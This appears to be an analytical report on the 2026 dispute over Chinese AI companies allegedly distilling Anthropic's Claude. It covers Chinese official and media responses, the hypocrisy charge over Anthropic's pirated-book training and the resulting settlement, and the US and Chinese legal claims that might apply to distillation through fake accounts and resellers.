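In April, the White House memo and the State Department's warnings to other countries made distillation a matter between governments. The following month, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) made several arguments that Chinese officials later used. It said that distillation was ordinary practice, that Americans applied a double standard, and that Washington was turning a technical question into a security threat.

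The official replies became much sharper in July. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 with Fable but, as Chow reported, gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same day. Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said China respected intellectual property, according to TVB's *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model*.

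China's Commerce Ministry answered a question on 27 July about American plans to investigate and perhaps sanction Chinese AI companies. It said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It also made Xian's point that the American and Chinese models had been released too close together, and said that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry said it would take "all measures necessary" to defend China's interests if American action substantially harmed them. The full text is in the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026).

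Two ministries responded to the three American agencies' advisory in September. Mao said that China's AI came from technological self-reliance, and told Washington to stop what she called unfounded accusations and smears. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, she did not address the allegations against any particular company, the disguised routing or the shared subscriptions.

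The Commerce Ministry gave a longer answer on 9 September, when a reporter asked what China thought of the advisory and the defences it recommended. In China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it went further than it had in July in three ways:

- It defended distillation itself, calling it a neutral method that helps models learn from each other and helps developing countries share in AI.
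- It attacked the rules that the Chinese companies had allegedly broken. Some American AI companies, it said, abused their market position by putting unfair terms such as "broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements.
- It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as an excuse to hold back Chinese AI companies.

The ministry also offered to discuss the matter in the AI talks that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold. It did not say in either statement whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax had used disguised accounts. Its complaint about geographic restrictions comes closest to an answer, because a company that considers the ban on Chinese customers unfair might feel justified in hiding its location. But Anthropic's rule against training competing models applies to customers everywhere, so lifting the geographic ban would not have allowed the alleged distillation.

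### The arguments in the Chinese media

ChinaTalk reported that the February accusation struck people in China as hypocritical politics and added to the resentment over the 2025 ban. *Anthropic 指控三家中国 AI 公司蒸馏数据训练模型* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site Solidot, summarised the accusation in a few sentences and noted that distillation was common, without taking sides.

#### Everyone distils

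Deep News, Fudan and the Commerce Ministry all made this argument, and it describes the industry correctly. Fudan cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early chatbots that researchers trained on text from OpenAI's models. But those researchers disclosed what they had done, whereas Anthropic complained about competitors using fake accounts.

The claim that Americans distil Chinese models is also partly right. Nvidia, for example, disclosed in 2025 that it had trained some of its Nemotron models on answers from DeepSeek's R1, though R1's licence expressly allows this. Fudan's own example, Anysphere's Composer 2, is not distillation, because Anysphere trained Kimi's published weights further instead of training another model on Kimi's answers.

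In June, IT之家's *又双标？Anthropic指责阿里巴巴蒸馏其AI* (2026) ("Double standards again? Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling its AI") reported that users on several platforms had found Claude Opus 4.8 calling itself Qwen or DeepSeek. This is as weak a sign of distillation as a Chinese model calling itself Claude, and resellers may have sold some of the users a different model.

#### Learning from answers is not theft

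Deep News compared distillation to reverse engineering, since the student model learns how the teacher behaves without copying its data. AI experts quoted by Shen said in July that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

The word "theft" also seems odd if a company paid for the answers, although Anthropic may have received little or nothing for some exchanges bought through a reseller.

#### Distillation cannot explain the models

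The state-run Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) argued in *正听* (2026) that K3 was too good to be a product of distillation, just as copying homework does not earn good marks. It cited K3's first place on a web programming leaderboard and the physicist Stephen Hsu's view that K3 was an original design built from scratch.

DeepSeek's own results contradict the comparison with copying homework. One of the small models it trained on R1's answers came close to R1 in competition mathematics, so training on another model's answers can produce very good results, at least on tests of that kind.

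The newspaper also relied on Nathan Lambert, who had written that people who thought Chinese laboratories made good models only by stealing should wake up. The newspaper used Lambert's views on K3 fairly, but left out his February judgement that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough of Claude's output to improve their models meaningfully.

Fudan argued this more carefully. It accepted that distillation could be a shortcut, but said that distillation could not supply inventions such as DeepSeek's more efficient ways of processing long texts. This is right about how the models work, and it fits the evidence that distillation mainly helps in the later stages of training.

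The Commerce Ministry did not argue in either of its statements that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter, although this is one of the best points in the company's favour. To make that argument, the ministry would have had to discuss exchanges it had never acknowledged.

#### The accusation serves American interests

In June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba, Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" out of anxiety about losing American dominance. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) also reports the view that Anthropic was using litigation to protect a monopoly, but the action it describes is a letter to two senators.

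The state broadcaster 央视 also called the American charge a lie, in the title of *望海观潮丨三大漏洞，拆穿美方指控中国大模型“非法蒸馏”谎言* (2026). The commercial press was just as suspicious of Anthropic's motives. 钛媒体's *急眼的Anthropic炒作蒸馏，背后是叙事权之战* described the dispute as a fight over who gets to define distillation. In September, the same site's *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic") said that the company's "AI safety" increasingly resembled a business.

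These writers had good reason to suspect a political purpose, since Anthropic used its February findings to argue for chip controls. But the findings could still be true even if publishing them served Anthropic's interests. The Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to deny the accusation or say nothing.

### Chinese writers who took the accusation seriously

Anthropic's September report changed the discussion by alleging that Chinese AI companies had exposed their own customers' data. *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), an article in the business magazine Caixin (财新), put this allegation in its headline. The article placed the Commerce Ministry's statement that the American charges had no basis below the headline. The ministry had issued that statement the day before Anthropic's report came out, so it was not responding to the claim about users' data.

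One alleged victim was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company. According to 林, Anthropic said that the engineer had given Kimi internal code from several Chinese companies and working access credentials, and that Moonshot had passed them to Claude. If so, Moonshot sent Chinese state companies' secrets to an American company that Beijing regards as hostile.

Some Chinese coverage exaggerated the allegation. 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) reported that Moonshot was forwarding customers' requests to Claude instead of handling them with Kimi, but Anthropic had alleged this of only some requests. The article also conflated the 5,380 accounts that carried almost 300,000 forwarded requests in ten days with the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted over three months.

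The harshest criticism of the companies came from a Chinese blogger on 12 September, in 虎嗅's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's large-model companies are politically stupid", 2026). The essay also accuses Anthropic of using the term "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract, opening fake accounts and secretly forwarding customers' requests. It says Anthropic did this to persuade Congress to outlaw training on another model's outputs.

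But the blogger thought the founders should have seen this coming. Their engineers asked only whether they could obtain Claude's reasoning and climb the leaderboards, and nobody considered how an American company might use the evidence in Washington. Investors made this worse, because their funds last only a few years, so they have little reason to worry about a political risk that might take ten years to appear. The essay says ByteDance had banned distillation because it had learned about such risks from its long fight over TikTok in the United States.

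The blogger did not want other companies to copy that ban completely, because it would close off a way of catching up. He or she instead recommended limited distillation that uses prepared questions, removes personal information and excludes real customers' data. This advice makes sense only if American models' answers are useful to Chinese developers, and official commentary played down their usefulness.

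Fudan made a similar concession in its May analysis. After arguing that Chinese progress came from Chinese innovation, it warned that American measures against distillation could suddenly raise the cost of the late stages of training and cause a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. The warning implies that some Chinese companies were relying on American models at the time, though Fudan expected them to respond by innovating faster.

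林 was more cautious about how much the companies depended on Claude. A company that forwarded requests to Claude would be relying on an American model to serve its customers as well as to train its own model. The extent of that reliance would depend on the share of requests it forwarded and how much the training data had improved its model, and neither Anthropic nor the Chinese companies had published those figures.

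## The charge of hypocrisy

Many people outside China also called Anthropic a hypocrite. On the day of the accusation, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, wrote on X that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and had paid "multi-billion dollar settlements" for the theft. Business Today's *Elon Musk criticises Anthropic over allegations about AI model training practices* (2026) reports that he attached screenshots of Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate.

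The notes mentioned a $1.5 billion settlement over books from shadow libraries (websites that distribute pirated copies) and a $3 billion lawsuit over songs, according to *You've Stolen Data Too* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that a Reddit commenter wrote "How the turn tables", a garbled proverb from the television comedy *The Office*.

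One critic, Stephen Pimentel, wrote that distilling a model through a public API is closely analogous to pre-training one on copyrighted text. He said AI companies wanted to use other people's data without permission but let nobody do the same to them. Another, Swapna Kumar Panda, asked why Anthropic could train on other people's work for free while companies that paid to use Claude were in the wrong. Tory Green, a co-founder of the computing company IO.Net, complained that Anthropic had trained on the open internet and then called it an attack when others learned from Claude, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Vs Musk* (2026). In the posts that the press quoted, none of the three denied that the Chinese campaigns had taken place.

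### What Anthropic downloaded

In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded 196,640 books from a collection called Books3. That June he took at least five million copies from the shadow library LibGen, and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* quotes these figures from a court ruling. The judge, William Alsup, found that Anthropic had known the copies were pirated, and in his *Order on Fair Use* he put the total at over seven million.

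Anthropic also spent millions of dollars on printed books, which it scanned and destroyed. Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued over the use of their work. On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled on each practice separately, mainly on whether it was fair use, the American rule that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for some purposes.

| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling |
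|---|---|
| Trained Claude on the authors' books | Fair use |
| Bought printed books and scanned them | Fair use |
| Built a permanent library from pirated copies | Not fair use; to go to trial |

Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) reports that the judge called the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic had used the books for a very different purpose from the authors'. He found the scanning acceptable because each digital copy replaced a printed one, according to PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense*.

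Under this ruling, Anthropic's liability did not depend on whether an author consented to the training. If Anthropic had bought a novel for $20, scanned it and trained Claude on the text, it would have owed the novelist nothing more. If it had downloaded the same novel from LibGen for its library, she could have sued over the download.

### The settlement

Anthropic settled before the trial. A new judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). It covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the $750 that courts most often award.

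The list includes only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time, so many authors whose books Anthropic pirated will get nothing from the settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and quotes an estimate of $3,127 per claimed work after fees. The publisher normally takes half if its contract with the author is still in force. By early September three law firms had filed two appeals over legal fees, and a class member had filed a third appeal, which could delay payment.

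The settlement ends claims over past copying of the listed works. It does not give Anthropic a licence, and it does not end claims over what Claude writes or over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. A group of 102 authors who opted out are suing separately. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026), Anthropic says that they sued too late and that their complaint describes what file-sharing software can do, not what Anthropic did.

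At the time of Musk's post, $1.5 billion was about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation. A critic could reasonably see that as a small price for a library that helped build the company.

### The music publishers' lawsuits

Music publishers have brought at least four suits over song lyrics. As far as is publicly known, none had produced a final judgment on fair use by early December 2026.

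| Publishers | Filed | Works | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concord, Universal and ABKCO | October 2023 | 499 | Fair use hearings in October 2026 |
| The same group | January 2026 | Over 20,000 | Some claims dismissed on 4 November, with permission to amend |
| BMG | March 2026 | 493 | Hearing on partial dismissal set for 24 February 2027 |
| Sony Music and Warner Chappell | 2026 | Unclear | No known ruling |

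In the first case, Anthropic agreed to keep guardrails that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. On 21 October, Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

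The second case is the $3 billion suit mentioned in the Community Notes. The publishers brought it after the authors' case revealed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books, and named Dario Amodei and Mann as defendants. Their claims about pirated downloads and training have probably survived, although Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* could give the impression that the whole suit failed in November. Anthropic had asked Lee to dismiss only the claims about Claude's outputs and about removing copyright information, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

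### Where Musk went beyond the record

Musk had good grounds for "stealing" and "massive scale". Alsup wrote that Anthropic had chosen to "steal" books, and the case involved seven million copies. "Guilty" is less precise, because this was a civil case that ended before trial.

Anthropic had agreed to one settlement, for $1.5 billion, not the "multi-billion dollar settlements" Musk described. Only the first $300 million had fallen due by February, according to the schedule in AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Musk may have added the $3 billion that the music publishers were demanding, but nobody had ordered Anthropic to pay that.

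He also blurred the ruling's most important distinction. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could train on books without the authors' permission, but objected to how it obtained some of its books.

### The argument behind the insult

Pimentel's criticism can be set out in four steps:

1. Anthropic trained Claude on other people's work without their consent.
2. The three Chinese companies trained their models on Claude's answers without Anthropic's consent.
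3. The two cases are alike in every way that matters.
4. So Anthropic cannot complain.

The first step is well established. The second is Anthropic's own allegation, and its published evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers is clearer than its evidence that they trained on those answers. Most of the disagreement is about the third step, where Anthropic's defenders can point to several differences.

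#### False identities

The companies allegedly lied about who and where they were to get something Anthropic had refused to sell them. Most of the text that AI companies train on was collected differently, since copying a public web page usually involves no such lie.

The argument is less convincing as a defence of the pirated library. Anthropic knew that LibGen had no right to distribute the books, even though it did not need a false name to use the site. The authors had no chance to refuse, just as Anthropic had none when it answered a disguised request.

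#### Payment

Panda argued that the Chinese companies at least paid. Some of the money probably never reached Anthropic, though, given how resellers get their accounts. Paying for a service also doesn't entitle a customer to use it however they like, just as renting a film doesn't entitle someone to sell copies of it.

The printed books are a better example for the critics. Anthropic bought a copy of each, used it in a way the author had not agreed to, and won in court. A company that paid full price for Claude's answers and trained on them would be doing something similar.

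#### The contract

Claude's customers accept terms that forbid them to train competing models, so Anthropic can complain of a broken agreement. An author usually can't, because someone who buys a novel makes no promise about AI training.

The critics can answer that a novelist's wishes don't count for less when she has no contract with Anthropic, because copyright binds everyone. Anthropic has also faced a contract claim itself. Reddit sued it for scraping the site and alleged that Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement.

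#### Copying a competitor

Distillation looks more like copying a product than learning from a book. A model trained on Claude's programming work is meant to do the same job as Claude for the same customers, whereas Claude is not a substitute for any particular novel.

Authors and songwriters reply that Claude competes with them too. A student who once bought a programming textbook may now ask Claude instead. American judges disagree about whether this competition matters. Alsup rejected the idea that competition from AI writing counts as harm if the writing does not itself infringe copyright. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that a judge in a similar case against Meta took the opposite view, although the authors in that case had not proved any harm.

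Anthropic benefited from Alsup's view. It is awkward for the company to argue that the textbook's author must accept competition from a model that learned from her book, but that Anthropic need not accept it from a model that learned from Claude.

#### National security

Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments could use distilled models for cyberattacks and surveillance, a danger nobody has attributed to pirating novels. Just Security also treats the distillation campaigns as part of a contest between states.

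If distilled models lack safeguards, the public has a reason to worry about distillation, but that doesn't show that Anthropic suffered a greater wrong than the authors did. The danger would be just as great if Anthropic had willingly sold Moonshot the same answers. The evidence that distilled models lack safeguards is also mixed.

### Whether Anthropic is inconsistent and whether it is right

What Anthropic did with books does not show that its accusation is false, which is one thing "Anthropic cannot complain" could mean. Whether three companies used 24,000 fake accounts has to be judged from server logs, payment records and the other evidence discussed earlier.

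The charge could also mean that Anthropic deserves little sympathy, which is a stronger point. Anthropic is inconsistent about permission. It has argued in court that it could train on authors' work without their permission, but it defines illicit distillation partly as distillation without the model owner's permission. It is less inconsistent about fraud, since critics have not shown that Anthropic collected training data through thousands of false accounts.

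Anthropic could defend a consistent rule, for example that anyone may learn from material they obtained honestly. Under that rule, the fake accounts would be wrong and the scanned books would be acceptable. But the LibGen downloads would also be wrong, and Anthropic would find it hard to object to a rival that paid for Claude openly and learned from its outputs.

The critics have a similar problem, because if the cases are alike and Anthropic wronged the authors, then the Chinese companies wronged Anthropic. Those companies may also have wronged the authors, since Claude's answers draw on what it learned from their books. Anyone who thinks the Chinese companies did nothing wrong cannot use the comparison to condemn Anthropic for training without consent. Pimentel called Anthropic's objection "deeply ironic", which avoids the problem because it doesn't commit him to defending distillation.

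Anthropic's inconsistency matters more when the company asks for government help. H.R. 8283, the House bill that would punish distillation, would protect the owners of closed American models but do nothing for people whose work was used to train those models. A member of Congress could believe Anthropic's accusation and still want the company to accept stronger rights for authors in return for that protection.

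### The ban on building competitors

A related complaint involves ordinary customers. A novelist whose books are in LibGen may find that Anthropic downloaded them to help build Claude, yet she breaks Anthropic's terms if she pays for Claude and uses its answers to train a rival writing assistant. OpenAI has a similar rule, according to Particle.news' *Musk Acknowledges xAI Used OpenAI Outputs to Train Grok in Federal Testimony*.

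The usual defence of the rule is economic. Anthropic pays for the research and computing that make Claude good at programming, and it would have less reason to do so if a competitor could get the results for the price of some API requests. Authors make much the same argument for copyright. National security cannot be the main reason for the rule, which also applies to customers in the United States.

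The rule is also broad. Claude can write, translate, summarise and program, so a model trained to do any one of these things might count as a competitor. A small company that wants to train a translation model on Claude's answers has to guess whether Anthropic would object, or ask Anthropic, a potential rival, for permission.

### American companies that distil each other

People in the industry had long assumed that American AI companies distilled one another's models, according to TechCrunch's report *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*. Musk gave the best confirmation later in 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk said that AI companies generally did it. When the lawyer took that as a yes, Musk answered "Partly", as quoted in WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has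 Used OpenAI's Models*.

Musk did not say which models xAI had used, how many answers it had collected or whether it had hidden its identity. He said it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own, which could mean testing a model rather than training it. He also had a reason to say that everyone distils, since that made xAI's conduct look normal.

His testimony is still better evidence than rumour, because he was speaking under oath about his own company. It shows that at least one leading American company did, to some extent, what Anthropic condemned the Chinese companies for doing. Whether Anthropic itself distilled a rival's model is a separate question, and the public evidence that it did is weak, consisting mainly of users' reports that Claude sometimes called itself Qwen or DeepSeek.

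Semafor described distillation as common but "less and less accepted". However, American companies have not treated each other as they treat Chinese rivals. OpenAI wrote to Congress about DeepSeek, but it does not appear to have published a count of xAI's requests or asked the government to punish xAI.

The testimony also leaves Musk open to the charge he made against Anthropic. In February he attacked it for taking training data, although his own company had trained partly on a competitor's model. His inconsistency does not change the fact that Anthropic downloaded the seven million books.

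## Whether the conduct broke the law

If Anthropic's account is true, the three companies broke its terms of service or paid others to break them, and some of the conduct may also have been fraud or unlawful computer access. Training a model on Claude's answers is probably not illegal in itself. Sokhansanj and Variant's *License to Distill* both conclude that the legal risk comes mainly from how a company gets the answers. Variant, a venture capital firm, has an interest in that conclusion because it wants distillation to stay available to challengers of the big laboratories. No American court appears to have ruled on the question, so lawyers have to argue from cases about web scraping, borrowed passwords and insurance quotes.

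### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, Anthropic would have to show a valid agreement, a broken promise and resulting harm. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers must also follow Anthropic's policy on which countries and regions it supports, and may not resell Claude without approval.

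Subscribers instead accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which contain similar bans, require accurate account information and forbid sharing logins. Anthropic's terms for Claude bought through Google's cloud (2024) set the same limits on competing models and regions.

The clearest breach is the use of Claude by companies that were barred from it. The ban on training with Claude's answers is easier to challenge, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a private version of copyright. Anthropic gives customers ownership of Claude's answers, then uses a standard contract to stop them from copying those answers into a training set. In 2024 a federal judge rejected the social network X's attempt to do something similar with its users' posts. Most courts let contract claims proceed, though. Variant thinks the rules on access would survive a challenge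 more easily than the ban on training.

When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping, Anthropic argued that Reddit's contract claim was really a copyright claim. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. Although Anthropic lost, the ruling would help it if it ever sued a distiller for breach of contract.

Even a successful claim might not bring in much money. The commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, however much the customer's new model earned. Read literally, they set the limit at zero for an account that ran entirely on free credits. California law, which governs these terms for customers outside Europe, does not let people use a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud, so Anthropic would have a reason to prove that the customer had lied.

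#### When a reseller opened the account

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a reseller opened the account, it accepted the terms and is responsible for everything done through that account. The AI company that paid the reseller may never have seen the terms.

Anthropic would then have to show that the agreement bound the company. It could try to show that the reseller acted as the company's agent, which would be easier in MiniMax's case if, as Anthropic alleges, MiniMax secretly owned a reseller. If DeepSeek's researchers opened accounts themselves, they clicked to accept the terms, and Anthropic could argue that they did so on DeepSeek's behalf.

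Other claims do not require a contract with the distiller. A company can be liable if it knows about a contract between others and deliberately gets one of them to break it. Anthropic could also claim unjust enrichment, meaning that the company gained unfairly at Anthropic's expense. A court would be more likely to accept this claim if the unfairness lay in the deception and not just the copying.

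A company that only bought saved transcripts is harder to hold liable, because it made no promise to Anthropic and may not have asked anyone else to break one.

#### Collecting from a company in China

Variant calls Anthropic's claims against the Chinese companies "a right without a remedy", because Anthropic could win a judgment but would rarely be able to enforce it. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments.

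The prospects for enforcement in China are slightly better for accounts under Anthropic's commercial terms, which send disputes to a private arbitrator in San Francisco. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. A Chinese court could still refuse if it found that the accused company had never agreed to arbitrate, or that enforcement would violate public policy.

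Anthropic could also look for assets elsewhere. MiniMax has earned most of its revenue outside mainland China and is listed in Hong Kong, whose courts also enforce foreign arbitration awards. Anthropic might therefore be able to collect on an award against MiniMax, but it would first have to prove that MiniMax was behind the accounts.

### Copyright

A copyright claim requires a protected work and copying of its original expression. Anthropic's best fact is that a distiller saves Claude's answers word for word in a training file. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* says that distillation copies behaviour and not text, but this describes only the finished student model.

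American copyright protects only works by human authors, which is the main obstacle to a copyright claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the courts confirmed that a machine cannot be the author. If Claude writes a function without creative help from a person, probably nobody owns a copyright in it. If a customer contributes enough to count as an author, the copyright normally belongs to the customer.

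Under its commercial terms, Anthropic also agrees that the customer "owns its Outputs" and transfers its own interest in them, "if any", provided the customer complies with the terms. A customer who broke the terms might therefore not receive that interest. But if an output has no human author, Anthropic has no copyright in it to keep.

Copyright does not cover skills. Suppose a student model learns from Claude to check for repeated numbers before looking for the second-largest number in a list. If it writes a new function with the same precaution, it has copied a method, which copyright leaves anyone free to use. American courts have even allowed companies to copy a competitor's program temporarily to learn how it works.

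Anthropic might try to claim the model's weights or its training data instead. But the weights may have no human author, because a training process sets them, and a distiller never sees them. Most of the training text belongs to other people. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concludes that AI companies probably own no rights in their models or the outputs.

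If Anthropic overcame these obstacles, the distiller could plead fair use, the defence Anthropic has relied on against lawsuits from authors and music publishers.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Taking it by improper means, including misrepresentation, is unlawful. The law allows people to study a product they bought honestly.

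The false identities fit the "improper means" part of trade secret law well. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a competitor used bots to collect millions of insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many could still misappropriate the database behind them.

The secret is harder to identify in Claude's case, because Anthropic shows Claude's ordinary answers to every customer who asks. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, finds it "a bit of a stretch" to call such outputs secret under British and European law.

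Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade secret protection. Sokhansanj accepted in July that the case would be different if distillers could get the full non-public reasoning, but said there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic alleged that several companies had obtained it. If Anthropic can prove this, a trade secret claim is considerably stronger than it looked in July, because Anthropic encrypts or summarises the reasoning to keep customers from reading it. The claim would be weaker for the February campaigns, because at that time Anthropic had reported only an attempt by Moonshot to extract the hidden reasoning.

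### Unauthorised computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may open a file does not go beyond their access merely by using the file for a forbidden purpose. An honest customer who trains a model on Claude's answers has therefore probably not violated the Act, despite breaking the contract.

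The best fact for Anthropic is that banned users came back through new accounts. Variant says courts in scraping cases have accepted that returning after the owner revokes access can be unauthorised. Using a stolen API key fits a claim of unauthorised access even better. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website.

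When Anthropic bans a reseller's account, DeepSeek does not necessarily learn that it must stay out too. A letter to DeepSeek would remove much of this doubt. Anthropic's public accusation may have had a similar effect, so the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and Moonshot in the summer would probably make a stronger case than those it reported in February.

In a civil suit, Anthropic would usually also have to prove a loss of at least $5,000. Tracing 24,000 accounts surely cost more than that, but courts disagree about whether the cost of an investigation counts if the computers were not damaged. Prosecutors can bring a basic charge without proving any loss. Just Security says this law may fit the conduct better than trade secret law does.

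### Getting round technical protection

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The effort to get past Anthropic's protection of Claude's reasoning comes closest to fitting this ban. Tricks to defeat automated checks on new accounts could also count. When Ticketmaster sued over software for beating CAPTCHA tests, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, a court found that the software probably broke this law.

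The claim has the same weakness as an ordinary copyright claim, because Claude's reasoning may not be a copyrighted work. Anthropic could point to the software behind its apps, which people helped write, but the distillers wanted Claude's answers rather than that software.

Evidence of stolen credentials may help a circumvention claim less than a hacking claim. One federal court held that a competitor who used a password issued to somebody else had not circumvented any access control, because entering a password is the normal way to gain access.

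### Fraud

Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through an important lie, using interstate or international communications. The false names and locations count as important lies because Anthropic would have refused the accounts if it had known the truth.

A company that paid full price could argue that it did not cheat Anthropic out of any money. The Supreme Court weakened that defence in 2025, when it held in *Kousisis v. United States* that lying to obtain a deal can be fraud even if the liar did not intend the victim to lose money. Prosecutors would still have to show that access to Claude counts as property and that the accused company knew about the lies. An engineer who bought cheap access on Taobao might not have known how the seller opened its accounts.

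The use of stolen cards is a simpler legal question, because paying with one is a crime whatever the buyer wants Claude for, and the cardholder is also a victim. But Anthropic made the stolen-card allegation about proxy services in general and has not tied particular cards to DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. The obvious defendant would be the person who used the card. The AI company would be at risk mainly if it took part in the theft or knew about it.

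The table compares these situations with an American start-up that pays for Claude under its own name and trains a competing model on the answers.

| Claim | Honest account | False identity | Stolen card or key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Possible, if the training ban is enforceable | Stronger, since the rules on access are broken too | Strong against an account holder, but a key thief may have agreed to nothing |
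| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Very weak | Plausible for hidden reasoning | Plausible for hidden reasoning |
| Computer access | Very weak | Plausible, especially after a ban | Strong for a stolen key |
| Technical protection | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
| Fraud | None | Plausible | Strong against whoever used it |

### Chinese law

China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reported, but Chinese law might not entirely favor the companies. Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has barred businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. The alleged use of fake accounts resembles the conduct this law prohibits.

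Anthropic would have to persuade a Chinese court that Claude's answers are such data, and that it suffered harm in a market it refuses to serve. Copyright would probably not help, because in 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that the copyright in an AI-generated picture belonged to the person who had written the prompts.

### Why nobody has sued

As of early December 2026, it appears that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has sued anyone over distillation and that US prosecutors have not charged anyone with it. A private arbitration could have taken place without public notice. The FBI joined the September advisory, which CyberScoop described as accusing Chinese companies of illegal distillation, but an advisory is not a criminal charge.

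Prosecutors have been more active in hardware cases. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the indictment of three people accused of diverting AI servers to China. Export law clearly covers such servers, and one of the defendants is a US citizen. A distillation case would rest on less settled law, and Just Security notes that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce, which is why it prefers sanctions.

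Banning an account is also much quicker for Anthropic than suing. The commercial terms let it suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken the rules. Before starting an arbitration, it would have to notify the other side and allow 45 days for an informal settlement. In a contested case, the defendant could demand the logs and detection methods that Anthropic has kept private. A public ruling against the training ban would also free American competitors to train on Claude's answers.

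Publicity carries fewer of these risks, and it can influence investors and Congress, which is considering new penalties. AI companies can also help each other block distillers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft.

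A suit against a reseller might be more practical than one against DeepSeek. The reseller accepted the terms, and some resellers have servers or bank accounts in countries where Anthropic could enforce a judgment. A reseller's payment records might also show which AI companies were its customers.
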